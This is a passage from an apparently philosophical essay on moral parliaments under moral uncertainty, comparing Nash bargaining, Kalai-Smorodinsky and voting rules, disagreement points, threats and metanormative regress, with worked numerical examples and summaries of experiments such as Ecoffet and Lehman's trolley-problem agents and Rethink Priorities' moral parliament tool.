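With both, a theory with a tenth of the credence gets about 2.6 per cent of the budget. It still does better than under random dictatorship, because that guaranteed share is worth 0.16 to it and a one-in-ten chance of the whole budget is worth only 0.1. But it gets little of the benefit from replacing the lottery with a compromise.

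The participant in the thread reported 0.95 and 0.28 for the first method and 0.98 and 0.16 for the second, and concluded that the first tends to favour the less probable theory. The second pair seems to be a mistake, because it is close to the result of counting credence in both places, although the participant described a bargain that starts from zero. With the corrected figures, the less probable theory does slightly better under the second method than under the first.

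A parliament can easily count credence twice by accident. The same thread points out that if every delegate bargains separately, the larger theory's gain appears ninety times in the product and the smaller theory's ten times, which has the same effect as the exponents. If the delegates would hold a lottery vote when talks fail, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, credence also sets the disagreement point.

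Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the double counting by dropping the exponents, but splitting a theory into copies then matters more than it did for Jane's savings. If the larger theory came in two identical versions with 45 per cent credence each, the smaller theory's score under random dictatorship would fall from 0.29 to 0.24. With nine versions of 10 per cent each, it would fall to 0.16, the same score as if credence had counted twice.

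The worst-case disagreement point with exponents avoids both problems in this example, and so does Kaczmarek and colleagues' own disagreement point. Theirs is a 90–10 split of the budget, which is already worth 0.95 to one theory and 0.32 to the other. Neither theory can improve on it without hurting the other, so the exponents make no difference. But when separate spending is wasteful, the theories have something to bargain over, and the choice of exponents matters again.

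### Threats

So far, the theories have taken the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to cover threats. Each player first commits to an action it will take if talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the players bargain from there. If they reach an agreement, nobody has to carry out a threat, so even one that would be very harmful to carry out may do no harm in the end.

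We can rewrite A's share in the control example as *x* = 0.75 + 0.25*d*₁ − 0.75*d*₂. Lowering B's value for breakdown by one unit helps A three times as much as lowering A's own value by one unit hurts it. A therefore gains from any threat that would hurt A less than three times as much as it would hurt B, and B gains only from threats above that ratio. The theory with more credence thus has an advantage in making threats as well as in dividing the gains.

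Suppose the theories start from the efficient status quo, worth 0.5 to each. A threatens to sabotage the agent's projects if talks fail, which would cost each theory 0.2. This moves the disagreement point to (0.3, 0.3) and raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.6. B can make a threat that would cost B 0.1 and A 0.4. If only B makes its threat, A's share falls to 0.475. If both do, A gets 0.575. Each theory does better by making its threat whatever the other does, so both would do so. In the earlier takeover dilemma, both blocs lost when both attacked, but here one theory's gain is the other's loss as long as they eventually agree. If they don't, A gets −0.1 and B gets 0.2, instead of 0.5 each.

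Threats also undermine the guarantee against elimination. B is safe under the status quo because it prefers breakdown to its own elimination. But if A can commit to an action worth 0 to A and −1/3 to B, B will give up all control to prevent it. A theory's survival therefore depends partly on what its opponents can threaten.

B might not believe such a threat unless A had some way to bind itself, because once talks have failed, sabotage would hurt A and gain it nothing. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) offers a firmer foundation for Nash's solution and extends it to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. By analogy, delegates who meet at every sitting might find threats easier to sustain than delegates who settle everything at once. An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to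 make credible threats even when everything is settled at once, because it could presumably make a threat binding the same way it makes an agreement binding.

Bostrom and Ord's ban on blackmail would rule out such threats if blackmail were clearly defined. A natural version of the ban would require each theory, if talks fail, to do whatever it would have done with nobody to influence. Theory A then couldn't threaten sabotage, because it prefers the agent's projects to succeed. Kaczmarek and colleagues' disagreement point already meets this requirement, because each theory spends its share on what it recommends.

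The definition of blackmail doesn't cover sincere preferences for outcomes the other side wants to avoid. The humans-only theory prefers the revised rat study on its merits, so funding it after failed talks would not be blackmail, but the all-species theory's bargaining position is as weak as if it were. It is hard to see how a rule could exclude this without restricting what theories can value.

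If the agent did allow threats, theories that condemn them would be at a disadvantage. In the example above, B gets 0.425 if both theories make threats, 0.4 if only A does, and 0.525 if only B does. A theory's influence would then depend partly on whether it permits coercion, which is hardly evidence that the theory is true.

A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread suggested replacing intelligent delegates with a fixed algorithm that decides which deals to accept. The Nash formula can serve as that algorithm if the agent chooses the disagreement point itself, because the theories then have no strategic choices to make. Alternatively, the agent could set a floor for each theory and treat any worse breakdown as equal to the floor. For real negotiators, this would mean pretending that a serious danger was harmless. That matters less for moral theories if the agent would never actually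 do what the breakdown involves.

### Which disagreement point should an agent use?

The worst-case point has the advantage of requiring no assumption about what happens if talks fail. Every theory starts from the bottom of its own scale, and credence affects the bargain only through the exponents. But the bottom of each scale depends on the available options, and the combined worst case may be impossible. The agent could then be choosing its permanent values by comparison with an outcome that can't happen, and adding a single option could change the result.

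Random dictatorship is a more natural picture of moral theories that fail to cooperate. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread recommended it as the outcome if theories don't trade. It gives every theory some chance of control, so it usually protects small theories well, at least on average. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the method is well defined only if each theory has a single favourite option, or if the other theories don't care how it breaks ties. At Kira's dinner, the 20 delegates who reject pork are equally happy with linguine and curry. The chance of curry after failed talks could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, which matters a lot to the delegates for all animals.

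Separate shares avoid the gamble and suit money well, but not every resource. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flood that threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent has enough bricks to block one shaft, which saves the animals inside but drowns the others. If the agent splits the bricks between the shafts, all the animals die. If the agent blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. Peter Singer's utilitarianism counts every animal equally, so it favours saving the canaries. Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe, so it favours saving the giraffes.

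If talks failed and each view used its own bricks, both would consider the result worse than giving the other view all the bricks. With exponents in the formula and 90 per cent credence in Singer's view, the agent would then save the canaries for certain, and Kagan's view would get nothing it wanted. Kaczmarek and colleagues reject dividing the bricks so literally. Their lottery for indivisible decisions again protects Kagan's view, because a 10 per cent chance of saving the giraffes is better for it than no chance. They would also expect the two views to agree on blocking neither shaft when the agent finds the views equally plausible.

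As a disagreement point, the status quo has the advantage that the agent can observe it and delegates can't change it by adding an option to a list. It also protects any theory that already has some influence. But that influence may be an accident of upbringing or design, and if the status quo is efficient, the agent can't correct it by bargaining. Delegates who expected bargaining could also use ordinary votes to improve their position first.

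Another participant in the thread proposed a more neutral starting point, the life of a typical decent person. Such a person is kind to their family, gives something to charity, tells white lies, cheats a little on their taxes and doesn't murder anyone. Most theories would probably rank this life above permanent rule by a rival theory, so starting there should protect them from elimination. But an agent that isn't a person may have no typical life to fall back on, and some theories rate the typical life as very bad.

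Doing nothing is the most dangerous disagreement point in the control example, although it looks like the most cautious. It is neutral only if inaction is about equally bad under every theory and not much worse than defeat. A delegate for a theory that makes the agent responsible for every death it fails to prevent will accept almost any terms to avoid inaction, while a delegate for a theory made up mainly of prohibitions can wait. For software, "doing nothing" could mean shutting down, making no new decisions, or continuing to follow its existing rules.

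For a permanent change of values, the best of these disagreement points seem to be separate shares where the resources are divisible and random dictatorship where they aren't. Under both, any theory with some credence normally does better if bargaining breaks down than if it is eliminated, and no theory is rewarded for threatening something it doesn't want. Both still favour theories whose sincere first choice is terrible for everybody else, and random dictatorship can count credence twice if it isn't applied carefully.

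Kaczmarek and colleagues criticise Greaves and Cotton-Barratt for leaving the disagreement point as a free variable, to be set at whatever value gives results that seem right. This criticism is especially strong in the control example, where a suitable disagreement point can justify any division of the agent, from everything for A to everything for B. Choosing the point by its results therefore comes close to choosing the division directly. Delegates who could choose the disagreement point themselves would look for one that the other side dreads.

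## A proposal to replace the bargaining method itself

Delegates who have agreed on a disagreement point can still argue about the formula for choosing the final deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use Nash's formula and mention several others, which they leave to later work. If a parliament wants to change its formula, the obvious way to decide is to use its current one. Only some formulas would be kept under this procedure.

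### Two alternatives to Nash

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) gives four conditions that only one solution for two parties can meet, and that solution differs from Nash's. This solution gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain, which is the most a party could gain over the disagreement point (the outcome if talks fail) without leaving the other party worse off than at that point.

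The plain sum, which is simpler, adds up the parties' gains and picks the option with the highest total. If we weight each theory's gain by credence, this is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness, so unlike the other two methods, it needs a common scale for the theories.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories. It can choose any of three options, worth (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) to the first and second theory respectively, or any lottery over them. If bargaining fails, both theories get 0, so each theory's best possible gain is 1.

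| Outcome | Product of gains | Sum of gains | Smaller share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 1.40 | 60% |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 0.44 | 1.33 | 67% |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

Nash's formula and the plain sum both choose (0.8, 0.6). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.67, 0.67), which the agent can reach through a lottery with a five-in-six chance of (0.8, 0.6) and a one-in-six chance of (0, 1). The first theory's delegates therefore prefer Nash's formula, and the second theory's prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky.

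The two solutions rest on different principles, which *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* calls independence and monotonicity. Independence means that if we remove some options but keep the chosen one, the choice stays the same. Monotonicity means that a party should not lose out when its prospects improve. If new options leave the first party's range of possible scores unchanged but raise the best score the second party can get alongside each of those scores, the second party should end up with at least as much as before. No standard solution satisfies both principles.

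In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example with options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the Nash solution selects the middle option. Suppose the agent then discovers an option worth (1, 0.6). For any score the first theory might get, the second theory's best available score is now at least as high as before. But the Nash solution switches to the new option, which leaves the second theory's delegates worse off, with 0.6 instead of 0.7. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, both theories would rise to about 0.71.

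Kalai-Smorodinsky has the opposite weakness, because a theory can gain from an option that nobody will choose. If we add an option worth (1.5, 0) to the three in the table, the first theory's best possible gain rises to 1.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.67, 0.67) to about (0.84, 0.56), while Nash's stays at (0.8, 0.6). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the defence that a party whose best case improves can reasonably aspire to more, and they think this has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. But Kalai-Smorodinsky would reward delegates for thinking up extravagant options, much as the worst-case disagreement point rewarded them for inviting appalling ones.

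A moral parliament would also have to adapt Kalai-Smorodinsky to unequal credences, since equal fractions give a theory with 1 per cent credence as much as one with 99 per cent. The natural fix is to make the fractions proportional to credence, but then the result depends on how we count theories. If we treated the first theory in the table as two identical theories with 25 per cent credence each, its score would fall from 0.67 to 0.4.

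### Letting each method choose its successor

Now suppose the parliament must choose between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky methods for this one decision. The delegates know which outcome each method would produce, so their options are (0.8, 0.6), (0.67, 0.67) and lotteries over the two. Failure to agree is still worth 0 to both.

A parliament that uses Nash will keep it, because 0.48 is the highest product available. The same is true in any single decision with a fixed disagreement point. Every rival method on the ballot picks its outcome from the original set of options and lotteries, and Nash's outcome has the highest product in that set, so no rival's outcome can have a higher one. For the same reason, a parliament that uses the plain sum will keep it, as will one that uses any other method that gives each outcome a fixed score and picks the highest.

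A parliament that uses Kalai-Smorodinsky would not vote to keep it for certain. If the only options are Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash, the first theory can get at most 0.8 and the second at most 0.67. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each theory the same fraction of its maximum, here 94 per cent, so the result is (0.75, 0.625). The parliament would reach this result by adopting Nash with probability 0.625 and otherwise keeping Kalai-Smorodinsky. If the delegates could reopen the question whenever the draw favoured Kalai-Smorodinsky, the method would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five draws.

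Oddly, the parliament would keep its method if the ballot also included two dictatorships, one for each theory. Each theory's best possible gain would again be 1, so the solution would return to (0.67, 0.67). Hermida-Rivera's stability result for lotteries likewise required every dictatorship to be on the ballot.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is safe from replacement only if its scale stays fixed. Newberry and Ord warn that rescaling theories to make them comparable can violate independence, and here that could lead the agent to replace the method. Suppose the agent has 40 per cent credence in the first theory and 60 per cent in the second, and rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the available options. With the original options, it picks (0.8, 0.6), which has a credence-weighted average of 0.68. If it then has to choose between this outcome and the Kalai-Smorodinsky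 outcome, (0.67, 0.67), rescaling turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted averages are now 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent switches to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

The survival of Nash bargaining is consistent with Koray's theorem that only dictatorship always survives. The theorem covers only rules that use the order in which voters rank the options, while Nash's formula also uses how much better one option is than another.

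### When each side proposes a method

The parliament could instead let each theory propose a bargaining method. Van Damme (1986) devised a two-party game of this kind in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. If the two methods give different outcomes, neither party may get more than its own method would give it. The parties then apply both methods to the remaining outcomes and repeat the process until the difference disappears.

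Suppose the first theory proposes Nash, which would give it 0.8, and the second proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky, which would give it 0.67. These become their maximum scores. The first theory's best possible gain has fallen by a fifth and the second's by a third, so Kalai-Smorodinsky now favours the first theory. Nash gives the first theory 0.8 in every round, but Kalai-Smorodinsky gives the second theory 0.625 in the next round, then 0.61, and eventually 0.6, which is what it would have got by proposing Nash.

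Van Damme restricted which methods the parties could propose. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, got the same result with a game that allows any method and any number of players. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's game can end in an inefficient outcome, but showed that a modified version leads to the same conclusions.

This supports Nash less than it seems to, because a different game can favour a different method. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) studies negotiations in which two players make claims, may revise them, and can finish with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result is the Nash solution if the players can't revise their claims, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can make every revision. A parliament that let its delegates compete over methods would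 still have to choose the rules of the competition, and that choice could determine which method wins.

### What happens if the delegates cannot agree on a method?

So far, failure to agree on a method has been worth 0 to both theories. In a real institution, the old rules would normally stay in force. If the parliament works this way, the disagreement point is the outcome of its current method.

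Every efficient method then stays in place. If the current method is Kalai-Smorodinsky, both theories get 0.67 when talks fail. A switch to Nash would reduce the second theory's score to 0.6, so its delegates would refuse. If the current method is Nash, the first theory's delegates would refuse a switch to Kalai-Smorodinsky. The same is true of any outcome on the Pareto frontier, including (1, 0), so a parliament that began as a dictatorship would remain one.

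An inefficient method is easier to replace, but the delegates may not agree on a replacement. Suppose the current method tosses a coin between the theories' favourites, which is worth 0.5 to each. If that is the disagreement point for the original decision, the plain sum gives (0.8, 0.6), Nash gives (0.75, 0.625) and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives (0.7, 0.65). Both theories would gain from any of these methods. But the first theory does best under the sum and the second under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and they have no agreed way of choosing among the three.

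The parliament could also toss a coin between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky if the theories failed to reach an agreement. The toss is worth about 0.73 to the first theory and 0.63 to the second. No agreement could be better for both, so the coin would decide, and even Nash would have only a 50% chance of being kept.

Nash's advantage also depends on there being only one decision. When Jenny applied Nash to her two decisions separately, she got an average of 0 under each theory, but she got 9 when she considered them together. A rule that let each theory settle the question it cared about more would also give both theories 9. A parliament that applied Nash one decision at a time would therefore use it to choose a different method. If it already bargained over both decisions together, it would have no reason to switch.

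### Who would vote for a rival theory of moral uncertainty?

Newberry and Ord compare theories of moral uncertainty to voting rules, so a moral parliament could also vote on those theories. The options are absolute power for the largest party, approval voting, and range voting, the scoring system that corresponds to maximising expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord add that this correspondence holds only if delegates vote honestly and make no deals.

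At Kira's dinner, the favourite theory leads to the pork pie and approval voting to the linguine. Newberry and Ord think expected choiceworthiness would plausibly favour the lentil curry, because much more is at stake according to the views that object to pork and clams. A delegate who cares only about tonight's dinner will support whichever method leads to the dish they think is right. The 40 human-only delegates want the favourite theory to decide, the 30 vertebrate delegates want approval voting, and the 10 all-animals delegates want range voting. The 20 who reject pork would accept either approval voting or range voting.

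For this dinner, each method would also choose itself. Under the favourite theory, the largest party would keep its absolute power. Under approval voting, approval voting would get 50 approvals, against 40 for the favourite theory and 30 for range voting. Under range voting, it would win because the curry has the highest score. So the method Kira ended up with would depend on which one she started with.

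Over a longer period, delegates have to consider what a method would do across many decisions. Recall blocs A and B, with 60 and 40 seats, which each value their own favourite policy at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. A would support absolute power for the largest party, since that is the same as majority rule here. Whether either bloc would support maximising expected choiceworthiness depends on the common scale. Suppose one unit on B's scale counts as *k* units on A's. The options then score:

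- 0.6 for A's favourite
- 0.4*k* for B's favourite
- 0.48 + 0.32*k* for the compromise.

The compromise wins if *k* is between 0.375 and 6. A gets everything below that range, and B gets everything above it. A motion to "maximise expected choiceworthiness" is therefore incomplete until it specifies a scale, and the delegates will fight over which one. Relatedly, Newberry and Ord say that different ways of comparing theories correspond to different limits on the scores delegates may give.

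If the blocs could agree to count their units equally, B would have protection that the lottery could not provide. Under range voting, A's motion for permanent majority rule would score 0.6, against 0.8 for keeping the compromise, so it would fail however often A proposed it. Nash's formula would also reject the motion, because B would gain nothing from it. But range voting protects B only while delegates score honestly. If A's 60 delegates gave the compromise 0 instead of 0.8, the compromise would average at most 0.4, and A's favourite would win with 0.6.

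### Which method should settle doubts about methods?

Delegates can rank methods by what they expect to get from them. The agent, however, may be unsure which method is the correct response to moral uncertainty. It might have 50 per cent credence in bargaining, 30 per cent in maximising expected choiceworthiness and 20 per cent in following the moral theory it finds most likely. If these methods lead to different choices, the agent seems to need a further method for choosing between them, and it could be unsure about that one too.

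In *Should you look before you leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Andrew Sepielli describes a conversation with an adviser who answers doubts about a moral rule with a meta-rule, and doubts about the meta-rule with a meta-meta-rule. Sepielli wanted morality to guide action, but there seems to be no limit to the number of rules one would need first.

Plant considers this problem for internal bargaining. By stipulation, each sub-agent is certain of its own moral theory, so it makes no sense to ask what an uncertain sub-agent should do. But Plant concedes that the whole agent would still divide its credence among bargaining and its rivals, and is unsure whether bargaining helps. Since the stipulation ensures that every delegate knows what it wants, a parliament could at least vote on methods. However, the vote would only show which method suits the delegates who currently have seats.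 As with a vote to redistribute seats, the result would give the agent no reason to change its beliefs.

### Doubts that shrink at every level

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to reach the top of the hierarchy, because the disagreement shrinks as the agent climbs. Philip Trammell has proved that this happens under certain conditions. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney calls Trammell's argument the most promising of its kind.

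Suppose an option is worth 0 on one moral theory and 1 on another, and the agent finds the theories equally plausible. It has 75 per cent credence in a method that takes the average, and 25 per cent in a cautious method that goes halfway from the average to the worst case. The averaging method gives the option 0.5 and the cautious method gives it 0.25. To resolve this disagreement, the agent applies both methods again, this time to the scores 0.5 and 0.25, weighted by its credence in each method. It then does the same with the new scores:

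| Level | Averaging method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The scores differ at every finite level, but the agent can calculate that they both converge to 0.4. If another option is certain to be worth 0.45, the agent should choose it. The averaging method initially ranked the risky option higher, but from the second level upwards both methods rank the safe one higher.

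Trammell's result requires the agent to consider only finitely many methods at each level. Every method must score every option on one shared scale. Each method must also be "compromising", meaning that when the scores from the level below differ, its score falls strictly between the highest and the lowest. These conditions guarantee convergence only if the hierarchy continues beyond all the finite levels. To get convergence along the finite levels alone, as in the table, Trammell also assumes that methods respond smoothly to small changes in the scores and that the same method is correct at every level.

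Tarsney objects that well-known methods break these conditions. Following the favourite theory is not compromising, since it adopts one theory's score. Many moral theories rank options without scoring them. An agent with unlimited reasoning ability should arguably also give some credence to infinitely many methods, with no limit on how high or low their scores can go.

An uncompromising method can determine the result even if the agent finds it very improbable. Suppose we replace the cautious method with one that always adopts the worst score, and give it only 5 per cent credence. The averaging method's score for the risky option then falls by 5 per cent at each level. After 45 further levels it is below 0.05, and its limit is 0. This is the same fanaticism that people complain about in moral theories, but here it occurs in a method for deciding between those theories.

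The need for a shared scale is an even bigger obstacle for a moral parliament, which is meant to work without one. Nash's products can't provide the scale, because they change whenever we rescale one theory's scores.

We could drop the scores and use each method to choose among the outcomes recommended at the level below. If the methods are Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, Nash gives (0.8, 0.6) at every level. Kalai-Smorodinsky's recommendation moves from (0.67, 0.67) to (0.75, 0.625) and then keeps approaching Nash's, exactly as it did in van Damme's game. The agent would end up with Nash's outcome even if it had 99 per cent credence in Kalai-Smorodinsky. This happens because Nash's recommendation stays fixed, which is hardly evidence that Nash is the right method.

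### Stopping the regress

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that people face an infinite regress. Someone may have doubts at any particular level, but it doesn't follow that they can have doubts at every level at once. Human minds are limited, and even working out what fourth-level uncertainty means is difficult. They therefore suggest that a person should move up the levels until they reach a theory they are not uncertain about, perhaps because they have never considered it, and follow that theory.

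They admit that this gives no answer to an agent who is uncertain at every level. Their proposal also applies to people who reject it, but they think the same is true of every theory. Even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who don't think they should do that.

Tarsney makes a stronger argument by considering an agent with no limits on its reasoning. Even this agent should have some doubt at every level, because basic principles of this kind are rarely certain. If rules applied only to agents who had resolved their doubts about them, this agent could never rationally choose anything. Tarsney finds that unacceptable and concludes that at least one rule must apply whatever the agent believes about it.

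According to Tarsney, Sepielli responds by accepting that we sometimes act on rules we have not fully justified. He thinks such a leap of faith is less reckless with a meta-rule than with an ordinary moral rule, and less reckless still with a rule one level higher. Tarsney thinks this is plausible for limited agents but too pessimistic for unlimited ones.

Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle as the fixed rule. It requires agents to respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do, which Tarsney interprets as maximising expected choiceworthiness. The agent's moral credences still matter, because they affect each option's expected choiceworthiness, but its credences about methods do not. Even an agent that was almost certain bargaining was correct would be rationally required to maximise. On this view, a parliament could at best help the agent estimate which option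 has the highest expected choiceworthiness, and a vote to adopt Nash's formula would have no authority.

The regress argument alone does not show that the enkratic principle must be the fixed rule. Tarsney acknowledges that many rules could be fixed in this way, and defends the choice of the enkratic principle on separate grounds. A moral parliament's amendment rule could be fixed instead, such as "use the current bargaining method until 67 delegates adopt another". If that rule applied whatever the agent thought of it, the regress would stop there, and the parliament could still change its bargaining method. The agent would have to accept the rule without a vote, because the delegates would need a rule before they could vote.

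## Working models in which the decision rule can be swapped

An amendment matters only if the new rule would change how the agent acts. A few existing models can test this by swapping the rule while keeping the theories and credences fixed.

### Trolleys on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained software agents by trial and error on versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for *X* people, where *X* ranges from 1 to 10, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so it scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −*X*. Deontology counts only harm the agent causes, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0.

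Nash voting is one of two voting rules that Ecoffet and Lehman compared. Each theory has its own neural network and an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The networks learn to vote tactically against each other. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and not to the Nash bargaining solution.

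Variance voting rules out tactical voting because the agent uses each theory's real scores. The agent rescales these scores so that all the theories have the same average variance across the situations it encounters, then picks the action with the highest credence-weighted total.

In a single trolley problem, the stakes don't affect the outcome of Nash voting. Both networks use all their votes, so the theory with more credence wins whether *X* is 2 or 10. When the agent faced two trolley problems with one vote budget for both, it sometimes saved votes for the second, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

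Under variance voting, the stakes always affect the decision. In a simplified version with one choice between two options, the agent diverts the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37 per cent, but from two people only if it is above 84 per cent. The stakes matter because the agent rescales over every value of *X* at once. If it rescaled for each dilemma separately, its decision would depend only on its credences, as Jenny's did when she took her two decisions one at a time.

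Another version of the problem offers a compromise. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, which scores −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology. It can divert the trolley towards two people, which scores −2 and −1, or do nothing, which again scores −*X* and 0. Apart from minor artefacts, the agents that used Nash voting never diverted the trolley. Those that used variance voting did so when the two credences were fairly close. The table assumes that *X* is 10. Its last two rows are calculations from these scores, not results from trained agents:

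| Rule | Credence in utilitarianism at which the agent is certain to divert the trolley | At 60 per cent credence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash voting | none | pushes the man |
| Variance voting, simplified | 14 to 80 per cent | diverts the trolley |
| Nash bargaining from each theory's worst score | 25 to 89 per cent | diverts the trolley |

If the agent had 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and could choose between the two voting rules for this dilemma, it would keep whichever rule it was already using. Under Nash voting, the utilitarian network would win the vote and keep the rule that lets the agent push the man. Under variance voting, the agent would refuse to switch to Nash voting as long as the scale stayed fixed, because utilitarianism would gain one unit and deontology would lose three.

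Variance voting has its own weakness, similar to Abdullah's trouble with the rat study. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the first problem, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. It is never the best option under either theory, but it increases the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones, so the rescaling shrinks the utilitarian advantage of diverting the trolley. In the simplified version with ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert it rises from 37 to 78 per cent. Nash voting gives the same results either way.

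They also considered and rejected rules that involve chance. Suppose a theory with 0.1 per cent credence implies that the internet should be shut down forever. If the agent holds a lottery at every time step, that theory has an even chance of winning at least once within about 700 steps. Holding one lottery over complete policies would reduce the risk, but different teams might each hold their own, and every change in credences would require another. Proportional chances voting may be safer than this suggests, since the other delegates could try offering the theory's delegates concessions to drop the shutdown.

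One experiment is directly relevant to delegates who vote for an amendment as a first step towards something else. A guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. With a standard learning method, the utilitarian side votes for the lie because it assumes that it will also control the next move. It then often loses the second vote, so the agent has lied but doesn't push the man. This is worse under deontology than doing nothing and no better under utilitarianism. Having each theory learn from what the agent actually does next fixed the problem.

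These results come from small grids, two theories and scores the researchers chose. They trained each variant once and reported the results as plots. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases they picked the plot they thought most representative.

### One budget, eight methods

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a moral parliament that anyone can run in a web browser. Users choose worldviews, give each a number of delegates, select candidate projects and pick a method for dividing money among them.

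The clearest comparison of methods is in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues. They give equal representation to six worldviews, including a utilitarian, a libertarian and one that prioritizes people in immediate danger. The parliament divides a COVID-19 budget among air filters for schools, enforcement of mask rules, antiviral drugs, vaccine research and vaccination outreach. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* adds the result for ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the weakest project in each round.

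| Method | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | the highest average score | everything to vaccine research |
| Borda or ranked-choice voting | one project, based on rankings | everything to vaccination outreach |
| Approval voting | the division that most delegates find good enough | vaccine research and outreach |
| Maximin | the best result for the least satisfied worldview | a very even split |
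| Moral marketplace | each worldview spends its own sixth | a varied split, with nothing for masks |
| Nash bargaining | the marketplace split, plus any trades | also varied |
| Favourite theory | whatever the largest worldview wants | none, because all six tie |

Depending on the decision rule, the same six worldviews can lead to all the money going to research, all of it going to outreach, or a bit going to nearly everything. Even under approval voting, only half of the delegates approved of the winning division of the money.

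These results assume that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. When Rethink Priorities assumed diminishing returns instead, maximising expected choiceworthiness gave only a slight majority of the money to the two vaccine projects, and maximin shifted towards antivirals. Changing this factual assumption therefore affected the maximising method's allocation about as much as changing the rule might have.

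Rethink Priorities based a second parliament, with unequal blocs, on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. About 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so utilitarians of various kinds got two thirds of the seats. When the parliament followed its largest worldview, the money went to reducing global catastrophic risks. When it maximised expected choiceworthiness, the money went to shrimp welfare and AI projects, and under ranked-choice voting it all went to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, the marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money widely.

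Nash bargaining and the marketplace gave very similar results in this parliament. This is unsurprising because the software uses the same disagreement point as Kaczmarek and colleagues, and that point can leave worldviews that have different favourite projects with little to trade.

The developers also tested a fund that warns the public about existential threats, in a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally. When they multiplied the fund's assumed benefits by about ten, it became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The result of Nash bargaining doesn't depend on the units a theory uses, but it can still change when one project improves relative to the others.

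The projects are hypothetical, and the developers report struggling to agree on the numbers that describe them. The software also adds up different kinds of value, so it cannot properly represent a theory with absolute prohibitions. More importantly for self-amendment, the user, not the delegates, picks the decision method. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest surveying participants about which methods they find fairest. Such a survey would at least show whether people with different moral views want different methods.

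### The highest sum or the highest product

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine asked people to judge between two rules without naming them. They described three groups of equal size and three health proposals, and asked which proposal was the "best compromise". For example, one proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, while another saves each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

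When the two rules disagreed and people saw only the numbers, they chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the highest sum in 37. Support for the product rose to 165 when they also saw a bar chart, even though the chart should have helped the sum if it helped either rule, because the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area.

One reason for caution is that asking for the best "compromise" may itself encourage people to choose an even split. Participants also had trouble with the task when they had no charts. In control questions where both rules favoured the same proposal, they picked it in only 56 of 132 responses, when guessing would have produced about 44. Finally, all the participants were American adults judging between groups of people, not between theories that one person finds plausible.

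The product also depends on the disagreement point. If failure to agree would cost each group $1,000, the groups' gains become $1,001, $1,101 and $1,101 under the first proposal and $1,051 each under the second. The first proposal then has the higher product as well as the higher sum. The experiment therefore supports using the product only when it is combined with a disagreement point close to zero.

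Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But on control questions where the rules agreed, built from the same few round numbers, it reliably chose the shared answer only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. It did better with more varied numbers, and smaller models did worse. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

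The most useful figures for a parliament considering an amendment may be how often the two rules disagree at all:

| Set of decisions | Share in which sum and product disagree |
|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101 | 0.8% |
| Invented scenarios with any outcome from 1 to 101 | 17% |
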